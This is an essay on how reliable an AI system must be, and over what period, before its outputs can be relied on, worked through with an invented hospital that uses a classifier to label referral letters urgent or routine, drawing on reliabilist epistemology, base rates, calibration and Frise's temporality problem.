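# How reliable an AI system must be before its outputs can be trusted, and over what period to judge it

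## What it means to trust an output

The reliability of an AI system is, roughly, how often its outputs are correct. People who use such systems rarely check every output before acting on it, since checking can take as long as doing the work by hand. Instead, they use some idea of how often the system has been right so far to judge whether it is reliable enough for their purpose. One theory in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, ties the justification of a belief to the reliability of whatever produced it. Statistics has methods for estimating reliability from a sample of checked outputs, and decision theory has methods for weighing the consequences of errors. Reliability is hard to judge largely because it varies over time and with the cases the system handles.

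The example here is an invented hospital that receives 1,000 referral letters a month and uses an AI system to label each one urgent or routine. A nurse at the booking desk uses the label to decide whether to offer the patient an early or a later appointment. Each week a clinician takes 50 of the letters, decides how each should have been labelled, and compares that decision with the system's label. A graded output is one whose correctness someone has checked in this way, independently of the system. The track record is all the graded outputs so far.

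### Relying and trusting

Most philosophers distinguish trusting a system from relying on it, though the nurse might use either word to mean the same thing. Richard Holton defines relying on something happening as planning on the supposition that it will happen, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* reports. The nurse can therefore rely on a label while doubting it a little, as long as she books the appointment as though it were right.

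Trust is usually understood as reliance plus something more, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Annette Baier identified it by the reactions that are appropriate when things go wrong. A person whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed but has not been betrayed, as they would be if a friend gave away their secret. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, makes the same point with the example of a physician. Patients count on her training, but they also expect her to act in their interest and may fairly blame her if she does not.

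Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that nobody can trust an AI system in this fuller sense. He grants that people can have confidence in a system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. But he argues that relying on a system is not trust, because it has no goodwill towards its users and cannot be held responsible for what it does. He was criticising a European Commission expert group that had proposed trust in AI as a goal, partly because he worried that talk of trusting the machine draws attention away from the people who built it and chose to use it.

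A rival account, which Ferrario and Loi (2022) call "trust as anti-monitoring" in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, requires much less. It links trust to how much a user still needs to monitor the system during use. A physician might test a system for a while, find that it does well, and at some point keep using it without looking for further evidence. On this account, she trusts it from then on. Durán and Pozzi object that this may still be plain reliance, because people rely on many things without constantly updating their beliefs about them.

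The objection seems right about the word "trust", but the account still describes something the hospital has to decide. In the sense that matters at the booking desk, trusting an output means acting on it as correct without first checking it. The hospital has the system so that the nurse can do this with each label. The clinician still grades 50 letters a week, but that is a check on the system as a whole and is consistent with the nurse not checking each label. Whether the nurse may act this way is a question about reliance, and it does not require the system to have motives.

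Reliability does not always settle even this narrower question. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that classified people as criminals from face photographs, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. A judge who sentenced someone based on the network's output would violate that person's right to due process, however accurate the network was.

### Being reliable and having reason to think so

Under process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable when a high enough share of the beliefs it produces are true. Computational reliabilism extends the theory to beliefs people base on simulations, algorithms and AI systems.

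Those two sentences don't require the believer to know that the process is reliable, which many philosophers have found hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts Laurence BonJour's 1980 counterexample, in which a man named Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such powers exist. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Although the process is reliable, most people feel that Norman isn't justified in believing this.

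Suppose the hospital had switched its system on without grading any letters, and the system happened to be excellent. The nurse's beliefs about which letters are urgent would then come from a reliable process, and she would be in much the same position as Norman. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) distinguish two kinds of justification. A belief has external justification if the process behind it is reliable, and internal justification if the person can give reasons for thinking so. The nurse would have only external justification. Schmidt and Blatt point out that computational reliabilism, unlike Goldman's theory, requires both kinds, and they think it should, because its purpose is to guide people who must answer for what they do with a computer's results. Nobody in the hospital can look up the system's true reliability, so they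 have to judge it from the track record and whatever else they know about how the system was built and tested.

People can also trust someone or something that isn't trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely thought she was a competent professional because they didn't know she was unqualified. Similarly, a hospital could trust an AI system after a year of good grades without knowing that it had failed the night before.

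### Which cases?

Suppose that 5% of the referral letters are urgent. This is the base rate, the share of cases the system sees that have the condition it is meant to detect. Suppose also that the system correctly labels 95% of the urgent letters and 95% of the routine ones. Its overall accuracy is then 95%, and a hospital manager might report only that figure.

Over two months, the system labels 2,000 letters, of which 100 are urgent and 1,900 are routine. It labels 95 of the urgent letters "urgent" and the other 5 "routine". It labels 1,805 of the routine letters "routine" and the other 95 "urgent". Of the 190 letters labelled "urgent", only 95 are urgent, so that label is right 50% of the time. Of the 1,810 letters labelled "routine", 1,805 are routine, so that label is right about 99.7% of the time.

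In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of urgent letters that the system labels correctly and $r$ the share of routine letters that it labels correctly, then

$$\text{share of "urgent" labels that are right} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)(1-r)}$$

With the hospital's numbers both terms in the denominator are 0.0475, which is why the answer is exactly one half. Urgent letters are as rare as the system's mistakes, so true and false alarms arrive in equal numbers. The same system would do quite differently elsewhere:

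| Base rate of urgent letters | Overall accuracy | "Urgent" label right | "Routine" label right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 16% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 95% | 83% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

(The table assumes that $s$ and $r$ stay at 95% when the base rate changes. They might not: a clinic with more urgent patients may also have more obviously urgent ones.)

How reliable the system is depends on which cases are meant, and no one figure is more correct than the others. A patient whose letter is urgent has a 95% chance of getting the right label. A consultant who receives a letter marked "urgent" should expect it to be a false alarm half the time. A nurse working through the routine pile will find almost no errors, but 5 urgent letters still end up there every two months, or 30 a year. The overall figure is arguably the least useful, because a machine that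 labelled every letter "routine" without reading it would also score 95%.

In machine learning, a model's accuracy depends by definition on which cases it is given. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains that accuracy is the probability that a model correctly labels a case drawn at random from a stated distribution, meaning a population in which each kind of case appears with a certain frequency. Classical theory lets researchers infer from a model's success on a sample how well it will do on further cases from the same population, but it doesn't support the same inference about cases from a different population.

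All the figures so far describe the system by itself, but what the patient experiences also depends on the nurse, who forms her own belief about each letter. Schmidt and Blatt therefore separate "computer reliability" from "human-computer reliability". In their example, a robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A novice concludes that there is certainly a door, while somebody who knows the system's weaknesses does not, so the same output can be part of a reliable process or an unreliable one. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) likewise treats the human and the AI as a single process, which it distinguishes from each occasion of its use. Reliability is a property of that process rather than of a single label, which is either right or wrong.

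A process is whatever produces the belief being judged. In the hospital, it is the system together with the nurse. If she accepts every label, the process is exactly as reliable as the system. If she rereads each letter marked "urgent" and moves 80 of the 95 false alarms back to the routine pile, leaving the truly urgent letters in place, the process gets 1,980 of 2,000 letters right, or 99%. The 5 urgent letters the system missed stay missed, because she rereads only those marked "urgent". If the false alarms wear her out and she books every patient as routine, the process still gets 95% right overall, the same as the system alone, but every urgent patient waits.

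### Which period?

Reliability also depends on the period over which it is measured, even when the cases stay the same. Suppose the process sorts 95% of the letters correctly for eleven months and 83% in the twelfth, with about the same number of letters each month. Its reliability is 94% over the year but 83% over the last month. The hospital will act on the labels only if at least 90% of them are right. That figure is its threshold, the lowest reliability at which it may rely on the outputs for a given purpose. The process meets the threshold over the year but not over the last month, and both calculations are correct.

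Defined fully, the reliability of a process is the share of its outputs that are correct over a stated set of cases and a stated period. That period is called the window. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing it the temporality problem.

The hospital cannot see at once whether each label is right. As Ferrario and colleagues observe, accuracy figures depend on knowing the correct answers, and someone who had the correct answer at the moment of decision would not need the system. The clinician's grades therefore cover only letters that have already gone through, not the one the nurse is deciding about. If the clinician picks the 50 letters at random, a week's grading will include two or three urgent ones on average, which is too few to judge how the system treats urgent letters. A longer window includes more urgent letters, but also older ones.

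Older grades mislead when there has been drift, which is a change over time in how often a system is right. The system may change, as when its supplier installs a new version. Its inputs may change, as when a new clinic begins to refer patients and its letters follow a different form. The world may change, so that a once harmless symptom becomes a warning sign and a letter worded as before now needs the other label. Or the users may change, as when the nurse stops rereading the letters marked "urgent". Grote and colleagues also distinguish shifts caused by background conditions from shifts caused by using the model. For example, if family doctors worked out which phrases lead to an "urgent" label and began to use them, the hospital's inputs would change because of the system.

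Some drift does not change overall accuracy. If the base rate fell from 5% to 1% and nothing else changed, accuracy would stay at 95%, but the share of "urgent" labels that are right would drop from one in two to about one in six.

In the working paper *Justifying our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2023), Ferrario describes an AI system's trustworthiness as relative to a time, and distinguishes how trustworthy the system is from how trustworthy its users perceive it to be. In the hospital, the system's actual trustworthiness can change overnight, but users' perception of it changes only as the grades come in, at 50 a week.

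The hospital therefore has three decisions to make. The first is where to set the threshold, which can differ between the two labels because a false alarm takes some of a clinician's time, while a missed urgent letter may seriously harm a patient. The second is the period over which the process must meet that threshold. The third is how a change after deployment should affect the hospital's trust in the labels. If a bad month follows eleven good ones, the hospital has to decide whether to stop acting on the labels or only grade more letters, and how much the good months should still count.

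## How high reliabilism sets the threshold

Process reliabilism makes justification depend on how often a process gets things right. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts it among the leading theories of justification. Neither Goldman nor the philosophers who extended his theory to computers have said how often is enough, apart from setting a lower limit of one half, so the theory does not give a hospital a specific pass mark for its labels.

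### What Goldman left vague

Goldman measures a process's reliability by its truth ratio, the share of true beliefs among all the beliefs it produces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which treats his 1979 paper and his 1986 book together, the ratio must exceed one half, presumably by a wide margin, but need not be 1, so a justified belief can be false. He left the exact threshold vague. Short definitions of the theory also differ on the threshold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives two, on which a reliable process produces "mostly true beliefs" or "a high ratio of true to false beliefs". A process that is right 55% of the time satisfies the first definition and probably fails the second.

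The vagueness fits Goldman's aim. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), he set out to explain the standards people already use when they call a belief justified, not to improve them. People use "justified" without a sharp boundary, so an accurate account of it shouldn't have one either. Similarly, defining "tall" as at least 183 centimetres would be precise but wrong about how people use the word.

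The hospital also needs a rule that the nurse can follow before she knows whether the next label is right, and Goldman's theory serves a different purpose. *The Internalist Conception of Justification* points out that reliabilism evaluates a belief that somebody already holds. It isn't a rule for deciding what to believe, and there is no guarantee that people can apply it to their own case.

Justification may also come in degrees. People tend to consider a belief better justified when they think the process behind it is more reliable. When 5% of letters were urgent, "routine" labels were right about 99.7% of the time and "urgent" labels half the time. If the nurse accepts every label, her belief that a letter is routine is therefore much better justified than her belief that a letter is urgent. She can rank the two beliefs without a cut-off, but she needs one at the booking desk because she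 has to offer each patient either an early appointment or a later one.

### An argument for more than one half

Philosophers have mostly asserted the lower limit of one half without arguing for it, as John Turri complained. Tolly tries to supply an argument in *Reliabilism Defended*, but it concerns knowledge. A justified belief can fall short of knowledge, so the argument doesn't show that justification has the same lower limit.

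Suppose the nurse knows that a letter is urgent and knows that she formed this belief by reading the label. She can then deduce that the label was not wrong this time. Tolly holds that if she makes this deduction competently, she also knows its conclusion, a principle he calls Process Closure. Rejecting it would make some very strange remarks reasonable, such as "This letter is urgent, I can tell from the label, but who knows whether the label is right?"

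Suppose that "urgent" labels are right only half the time. If the nurse knew from the label that the letter was urgent, she could also come to know that the label was right, with no evidence but the label itself, even though it was just as likely to be wrong. Tolly finds that implausible. Rather than give up Process Closure, he concludes that she never knew the letter was urgent. In general, a process that is right 50% of the time or less cannot produce knowledge.

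One difficulty is that the result seems strange at higher levels of reliability too. If the label were right 95% of the time, it would still be odd for the nurse to learn just by looking at it that it was right on this occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related case from Vogel (2000). A driver named Roxanne sees that her fuel gauge reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge was accurate this time. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, without ever having checked the tank. Her conclusion looks illegitimate even if the gauge is excellent. Tolly could reply that a 50% process is also right only by chance. That seems correct, but his conclusion then rests mainly on the appeal to chance, and a process that is right 51% of the time depends on chance almost as much.

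Turri's own objection is that one half looks like the chance level only if every question has two possible answers. Tolly illustrates this with Tim, a biologist who sees a patient with mild symptoms. Tim knows that 101 conditions cause these symptoms in his region. The common cold accounts for 50% of cases and each of the other 100 conditions for 0.5%. Tim correctly concludes that the patient has a cold. On Turri's view he could know this, even though his method is right only half the time, because a cold is a hundred times as likely as any other single condition.

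Tolly replies by grouping the 100 other conditions into a single alternative, "something else". If Tim can know that the answer is "a cold" rather than any of the 100, he can deduce that it is "a cold" rather than "something else". But those two answers are equally likely, so he would be right about that only by chance. Tolly also supposes that colds always raise the patient's count of T-cells, a type of white blood cell, and that the other conditions never do. Tim would then have to say that he knows the patient has a cold and that colds raise the count, but has no idea whether this patient's count is raised.

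Turri also offers a counterexample from the television series *House*. Its doctor usually gets two or three diagnoses wrong before he reaches the right one, yet viewers feel that by the end he knows what is wrong with the patient. Tolly replies that by then House has ruled out several alternatives and often has new evidence. For Tolly, the relevant process is diagnosis from all this evidence, and there is no reason to think that it is right only half the time. This reply works only if the process should be described that narrowly, and philosophers disagree about how to describe processes.

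Turri's remaining argument is that knowledge is an achievement, and achievements can come from abilities that usually fail, so knowledge can too. The best baseball hitters succeed in only about a third of their attempts, and the best hockey players score with about one shot in eight, but their hits and goals are still achievements. Tolly replies that a hitter who often misses still has very reliable component skills, such as being able to swing the bat when he tries to. He also thinks that knowledge is special because people can extend it by deduction, and his own argument relies on this.

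Tolly's reply about open questions seems the strongest of these, but the hospital case barely depends on it, because a letter is either urgent or routine. If Tolly is right, an "urgent" label that is correct half the time cannot by itself give the nurse knowledge. But a label that is correct 51% of the time passes his test, just as one that is correct 99% of the time does.

### Reliabilism for computers

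Computational reliabilism began as a theory about simulations. A simulation can involve more steps than any person could check, so Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018 that people could justify believing its results by pointing to its reliability. Their definition, which Schmidt and Blatt quote, closely follows Goldman's but replaces the reliable mental process with a computational one.

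Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that a program computes what its designers intended and that its results match the world. The second is robustness analysis, which means varying the assumptions to see whether the results hold. The other two are expert knowledge and the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. The clinician's weekly grading is a kind of validation, and the history would include how similar systems had performed in other hospitals.

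*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". The first covers technical performance, including accuracy and the handling of data. The second covers how well the system implements scientific concepts and theories. The third is social and covers whether scientists and the public accept the system after debate, testing and attempts to replicate its results. Durán calls an algorithm reliable if it produces true outputs "most of the time", by which he means its propensity to do so over an appropriate range of cases. That propensity may differ from the algorithm's track record so far.

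Durán argues that a high score on one indicator isn't enough to make a system reliable. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang used about 1,850 identity photographs to build a neural network that classified people as criminals from their faces. It scored 0.954, which Durán reads as an accuracy of about 95%, though the score is the area under a curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because nothing in the network connects facial features to what psychologists, lawyers or social scientists understand about crime.

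This verdict is hard to reconcile with "true outputs most of the time" if the network was right 95% of the time. The propensity reading helps, because it treats Durán's indicators as evidence of how often a system would be right, while the truth ratio still determines whether it is reliable. With no known connection between faces and crime, the pattern the network found may well be specific to the photographs Wu and Zhang collected, and Durán doubts that the network's accuracy would hold on a larger and more diverse set. His other example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, also fits this reading. The system, which recommends cancer treatments, did well in the US market, but only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark agreed with what local clinicians thought best.

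Durán doesn't say how much evidence of each type a system needs, or what proportion counts as "most of the time". He thinks the weight of each indicator depends on the context, including the goals and values at stake.

### Whether higher stakes raise the threshold

Schmidt and Blatt regard the lack of a threshold as one of two major flaws in computational reliabilism. The other is that the definition assigns reliability to the computer alone and leaves out the user. They suggest that, at minimum, true beliefs should outnumber false ones, which matches Goldman's threshold of one half. They expect many uses to need a much higher rate, with separate limits for false positives and false negatives.

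They use a pair of examples known as the bank cases to explain how the threshold could vary. You drive to your bank on a Friday to deposit a cheque and find long queues. You remember that the bank opens on Saturdays, so you go home and plan to return the next day. If missing the deposit means a small fine, most people are inclined to say you knew the bank would be open. If missing it would be disastrous, many people want to say that you didn't know, and that you should have checked whether the opening hours had changed. Your memory is the same in both cases, and the bank does open.

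Pragmatic encroachment is the view that the stakes affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. Applying this view to computers, Schmidt and Blatt conclude that when more is at stake, a larger share of the beliefs that a process produces must be true for it to count as reliable. The person using the computer must also give a fuller account of why the process is reliable. In the hospital, a high overall accuracy might then be enough for counting letters but not for delaying a patient's appointment. The same might be true of a short statement from the supplier, given as the reason for considering the process reliable.

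Their main example is a robot from a German research project named KIARA, which helps emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. A police officer steers it remotely through a building while it maps the radiation. At present the map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it may not show other kinds of contamination. Gamma rays can also mask alpha and beta rays, which then don't appear on the map. An officer who doesn't know this may conclude that an unmarked room is safe, even when the robot is working as its developers intended.

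Schmidt and Blatt argue that the officer's beliefs must be true at a very high rate, since a mistake could put the public and the emergency workers in extreme danger. They add that, for the part of the system that detects people, error rates for different social groups matter as well as the overall rate. They don't say what any of these rates should be.

The officer cannot measure them. The robot's software may come from hundreds of developers, and most users know little about how it works. Schmidt and Blatt think such users need certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to scrutiny. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model" listing the main components and design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. Certifiers could also require something like a clinical trial. They would have to examine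 how users are trained, because the officer's understanding is part of the process.

This is a sensible division of labour, and it would help a nurse who cannot test the hospital's system herself. But the certifiers, like everyone else, would still have to decide how reliable a system must be for a given use.

Some philosophers, known as purists, reject pragmatic encroachment. They hold that justification depends only on things that bear on whether a belief is true, such as the evidence for it. In the bank cases you have the same evidence on both Fridays, so on their view you are equally justified in believing that the bank will open. Purists can agree that you ought to check when being wrong could be disastrous, but they think higher stakes change what you should do, not how justified your belief is.

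A defender of encroachment can reply that this separates knowledge from action too sharply. "I know the bank will be open tomorrow, but I must go in and check" sounds wrong, and one explanation is that people are entitled to act on what they know. The purist has a good reply. Suppose an administrator uses the label "routine" on a letter to compile annual statistics, while a nurse uses it to decide how long the patient waits. On the encroachment view, the administrator could be justified in believing that the letter is routine while the nurse is not, which is odd if they have the same information.

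Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge this dispute without trying to settle it. The hospital can mostly set its threshold for relying on labels without settling it either, because both sides agree that the nurse needs a more accurate process than the administrator before she acts. The disagreement might matter more to an inquiry after a patient came to harm, if it had to decide whether the nurse's belief was unjustified or only her decision to act on it.

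### Rare but serious errors

A process can meet a very high threshold and still make a serious mistake. In a recorded talk from 2020, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys argued that one such mistake can be enough for us to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if it hardly affects the share of correct outputs. He called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors". Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) gives the example of a face-detection program that has always identified the right suspects and then identifies an innocent person.

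Durán also applies the idea to the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch on its first flight. Part of its navigation software came from the earlier Ariane 4. The software failed when it had to convert a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a smaller format and the number was too large to fit. The system had worked on Ariane 4 and in testing for Ariane 5, so one failure made little difference to its record, but nobody would have used it unchanged on the next flight.

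In the hospital, the equivalent might be a letter describing an obvious emergency that the system labels "routine". Among 1,000 letters in a month, that one error lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. By Humphreys's argument, the hospital should consider what kinds of errors the system makes as well as how many.

Durán accepts that this is a real challenge to reliabilism, but he doesn't think every serious error should end trust. He first separates random errors from systematic ones. A random error is a one-off malfunction, which he compares to a wrong guess on one question by a student who understands the mathematics. He proposes running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions to find out which kind of error has occurred. If the same serious error happens again, it is probably systematic.

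He makes three further proposals for dealing with systematic errors. If conditions have changed, as when face detection got worse because people began to wear surgical masks, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the algorithm. If users have been judging reliability by the wrong indicator and a better one becomes available, they should switch to it, even if that means giving up their belief in the output. And if nobody thought of the relevant indicator, experts should examine the output and decide together whether to keep trusting the algorithm. His example is NarxCare, a system for assessing the risk of drug misuse, which wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name.

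The rerun test looks more useful for faulty hardware than for a trained classifier. Many classifiers always give the same output for the same input, so every mistake they make would count as systematic. Durán concedes that a rerun isn't always possible and that his conditions probably won't cover every serious error. He assumes that the relevant community will recognise a serious error, and gives no rule for telling one from an ordinary error.

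On the central point, though, he seems to be right. He suspects that Humphreys is asking for more certainty than any theory of knowledge could offer, and a little arithmetic supports him. Suppose the hospital's system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a terrible mistake on any letter, and that mistakes are independent of each other. The chance of at least one such mistake in $n$ letters is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

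At 12,000 letters a year, the chance of at least one terrible mistake is about 70% in the first year and 97% over three years. If one such mistake were always enough to end trust, the hospital would almost certainly have to abandon a system that makes a terrible mistake in only one letter in 10,000. A smaller hospital could keep the same system for years, only because it receives fewer letters.

Humphreys is still right that a single overall accuracy figure is too crude. The hospital could keep a threshold but account for severity by setting a separate, much stricter limit on terrible mistakes. It should also find out why each one happened. If the system labelled the emergency "routine" because it ignores handwritten notes, it will mislabel other letters for the same reason, and the hospital could not have learned this from the accuracy figure.

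### Confidence instead of a threshold

Perhaps looking for a threshold is a mistake. Beliefs come in degrees, and a nurse who is 50% confident that a letter is urgent has not made an error just because the letter turns out to be routine. Several philosophers have therefore tried to say what makes a degree of confidence justified without first dividing processes into reliable and unreliable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals by Jeff Dunn (2015), Weng Hong Tang (2016) and Richard Pettigrew (2021).

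One way to measure such a process is the Brier score, which penalises confidence for its distance from the truth. If $c$ is a person's confidence in a claim, and $t$ is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, the score is $(c - t)^2$, and lower scores are better. Confidence of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the claim is true and 0.36 if it is false. The average score measures how reliable the process is.

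Dunn and Tang object that a process which only produces middling confidence can never do well on this measure, even when middling confidence is appropriate. Tang's example is a vague silhouette that might be a horse. If the evidence supports only 60% confidence that it is one, being 60% confident seems perfectly justified.

An alternative standard requires only that confidence match accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain, and similarly for every other figure she uses. A nurse who knew the hospital's numbers could also be well calibrated, by being 50% confident that a letter marked "urgent" is urgent and about 0.3% confident that a letter marked "routine" is urgent.

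Calibration has a weakness of its own, which is that someone can achieve it while ignoring most of the evidence. A second nurse who never looked at the labels, and gave every letter a 5% chance of being urgent, would be just as well calibrated as the first:

| | Confidence that a letter is urgent | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse who uses the labels | 50% if marked "urgent", 0.3% if marked "routine" | Yes | 0.026 |
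| Nurse who ignores them | 5% for every letter | Yes | 0.048 |

The Brier score distinguishes the two nurses, but calibration doesn't. Tang makes a more general version of this objection. He proposes that confidence is justified only if it is based on some ground and roughly equals the objective probability that the claim is true given that ground. For the first nurse, the ground would be the label. Pettigrew argues that calibration can also take account of a person's evidence, and that calibration and a version of Tang's proposal then count exactly the same degrees of confidence as justified.

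This is an improvement for the hospital, because it explains how labels that are often wrong can still be useful. A label that raises the chance of urgency from 5% to 50% is informative, even though it falls short of the limits that Goldman and Tolly set. But even without a threshold for belief, the nurse needs a level of confidence at which she switches from offering a later appointment to offering an early one.

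Suppose, for illustration, that the nurse should book an early appointment whenever the chance that a letter is urgent exceeds 2%. If only 1% of letters were urgent, "urgent" labels would be right 16% of the time, and she should still act on them, even though she would believe that each one was probably wrong. But she should rely on "routine" labels only if they were right at least 98% of the time. The threshold for relying on an output can therefore be far below 50% or close to 100%, depending on what the nurse does with it, and neither figure follows from the meaning of "justified" or "knowledge".

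Calibration itself is also somewhat vague, because Tang requires only an approximate match between confidence and accuracy. If the nurse is 50% confident in "urgent" labels and 45% of them are right, whether that is close enough again depends on what she is going to do.

Philosophical argument can help the hospital decide what its threshold should apply to. There are good reasons to judge the nurse and the system together, to treat the two labels separately, and to count the most serious errors on their own. There are also good reasons to require more accuracy when a mistake would do more harm, whether or not the stakes affect justification. But these arguments give no reason to prefer a threshold of 90% to one of 85%, and a better definition of justified belief probably wouldn't either. To choose between those figures, the hospital would have to know how much harm a missed urgent letter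 does and how many wasted early appointments it would accept to avoid missing one.

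## Which period and which cases reliabilism counts

Even with a 90% threshold, the hospital could not say whether its system was reliable until it had decided which labels to count. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, pointed out that reliabilists had rarely said which period matters. He named this the temporality problem and asked them for a principled answer. One of his examples is storm forecasting, which became more accurate when forecasters got better instruments and may become less accurate again if climate change makes the weather more erratic. Unless reliabilists specify a period, they cannot use their theory to judge a belief based on a storm forecast.

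Goldman left this open too. His 1979 paper describes a benevolent demon who will soon start making people's wishes come true, so that wishful thinking will produce mostly true beliefs in the long run. As Frise observes, Goldman didn't make clear whether wishful thinking was already reliable before the demon started.

### Five accounts of the period

Suppose the system labels 1,000 letters a month and gets 95% right in each of its first nine months and 70% in each of the next three. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the hospital can find out whether each label was right. Let $R(a,b)$ be the share of outputs between times $a$ and $b$ that are correct, where time 0 is the time of the first output. Let $\theta$ be the threshold, here 90%. Frise defines five accounts of reliability, which differ in the values of $a$ and $b$.

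Enduring Reliability requires that $R(0,t) \ge \theta$ at every time $t$ from the first output onwards, including future times. The system's lifetime record falls below 90% in month twelve, so on this account it was never reliable, even in month one. A single early mistake can also disqualify a new system permanently, because its record drops below 90% if any of its first nine labels is wrong. A system that is right 95% of the time has about a 37% chance of making a mistake that early.

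Opportune Reliability requires only that $R(0,t_n) \ge \theta$ at one important time $t_n$. If that time is the end of month nine, the system counts as reliable throughout, including the three months in which it gets 30% of the letters wrong, but if it is the end of month twelve, the system counts as unreliable throughout. On one version, $t_n$ is the time of the process's final output, so the hospital could learn whether it had been right to use the system only after it had stopped using it for good.

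Period Reliability requires $R(t_m,t_n) \ge \theta$ over one fixed period, which need not begin with the first output. Reliability is 95% over months one to nine and 82.5% over months seven to twelve. The verdict would apply to every month, whichever period the hospital chose.

Frise calls these three accounts static because they treat a process as either always reliable or never reliable. They are of little use to a hospital that wants to know whether a process's reliability has changed. His other two accounts are dynamic, so a process can be reliable in March and unreliable in April.

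On Historical Reliability, a process is reliable at time $t$ when $R(0,t) \ge \theta$, so every output up to $t$ counts equally. The system's lifetime accuracy is 92.5% after month ten, 90.5% after month eleven and 88.8% after month twelve. The system therefore still counts as reliable two months after its accuracy fell to 70%.

The delay comes from the good months. By the end of month nine the system has 8,550 correct labels, 450 more than a 90% threshold requires. In the bad months it falls short of the threshold by 0.2 correct labels per letter, so it uses up the surplus after 2,250 more letters, about a week into month twelve. By then the nurse has accepted about 675 wrong labels. In general, if a process gets a share $p_0$ of its first $n$ outputs right, and then drops to a share $p_1$ below the threshold, its lifetime record reaches the threshold after a further

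$$\frac{n\,(p_0 - \theta)}{\theta - p_1}$$

outputs. The longer and better the record, the longer a failing system counts as reliable. After three good years instead of nine good months, the same fall would take nine months to show. A smaller fall, from 95% to 88% after nine good months, would take almost two years.

The lifetime record is also slow to reflect a repair. If the supplier repaired the system at the end of month twelve and its accuracy went back to 95%, the lifetime record would not return to 90% until the end of month fifteen. Under Historical Reliability, the system would then count as reliable in months ten and eleven, when it was right 70% of the time, and as unreliable for the three months after its repair, when it was right 95% of the time.

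On Proximate Reliability, a process is reliable at time $t$ when enough of its outputs near $t$ are correct. Frise doesn't say how near they must be. With a window of one month ending today, the share of correct outputs drops below 90% in the first week of month ten, after about 200 letters, and reaches 70% by the end of that month. But "near" could include the near future. If the window ran from two weeks before today to two weeks after, the system would become unreliable more than a week before its accuracy fell, when nobody could have known.

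| Account | Month 9 | Month 10 | Month 11 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduring | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Opportune, judged at the end of month 9 | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable |
| Period, months 7 to 12 | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Historical | Reliable (95%) | Reliable (92.5%) | Reliable (90.5%) | Unreliable (88.8%) |
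| Proximate, one month ending now | Reliable (95%) | Unreliable (70%) | Unreliable (70%) | Unreliable (70%) |

(The verdicts are for the end of each month.)

For the decision at the booking desk, a Proximate window that covers only the past is the best of the five. The nurse wants to know how far she can rely on the next label, and the labels from month three are little help with that once the system has changed. Frise, however, argues that no account gives reliabilists what they need, and raises three general objections.

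### Whether the objections apply to a hospital

Most people are sure that a guess is unjustified and that a belief that takes perception at face value is justified. The first objection, which Frise calls the unnatural deduction problem, starts from these judgments. If reliabilism is true and guesses are unjustified, guessing must be unreliable, so its truth ratio must be too low over whatever period counts. But the ratio isn't too low in every possible history. In one that Frise calls Blindluck, our evolutionary ancestors' senses took in information that could not yet reach consciousness. They had to guess about their surroundings, but the unconscious information made most of their guesses right. They guessed so often that guessing has produced more true beliefs than false ones to this day.

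If the distant past counts, a reliabilist could conclude merely by thinking about justification that nothing like Blindluck ever happened. A reliabilist could also rule out Frise's similar story about the future, in which most people live in a simulation and perception ends up producing mostly false beliefs. Frise finds it absurd that anybody could learn such things this way. Reliabilists could avoid these particular conclusions by counting only a short period around the present, but Frise considers that arbitrary because the few years we happen to know best would then settle what is justified at all times.

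The hospital doesn't need to reason this way, because it grades letters first and then decides whether the nurse may rely on the labels. A manager who argued that the system must still be accurate because the nurse is obviously entitled to rely on its labels would be making an unnatural deduction. Grading letters for a week would be a much better way to find out. The charge of arbitrariness is also much weaker here, because the hospital only needs a period that helps it predict next month's labels, not one that settles justification for everyone.

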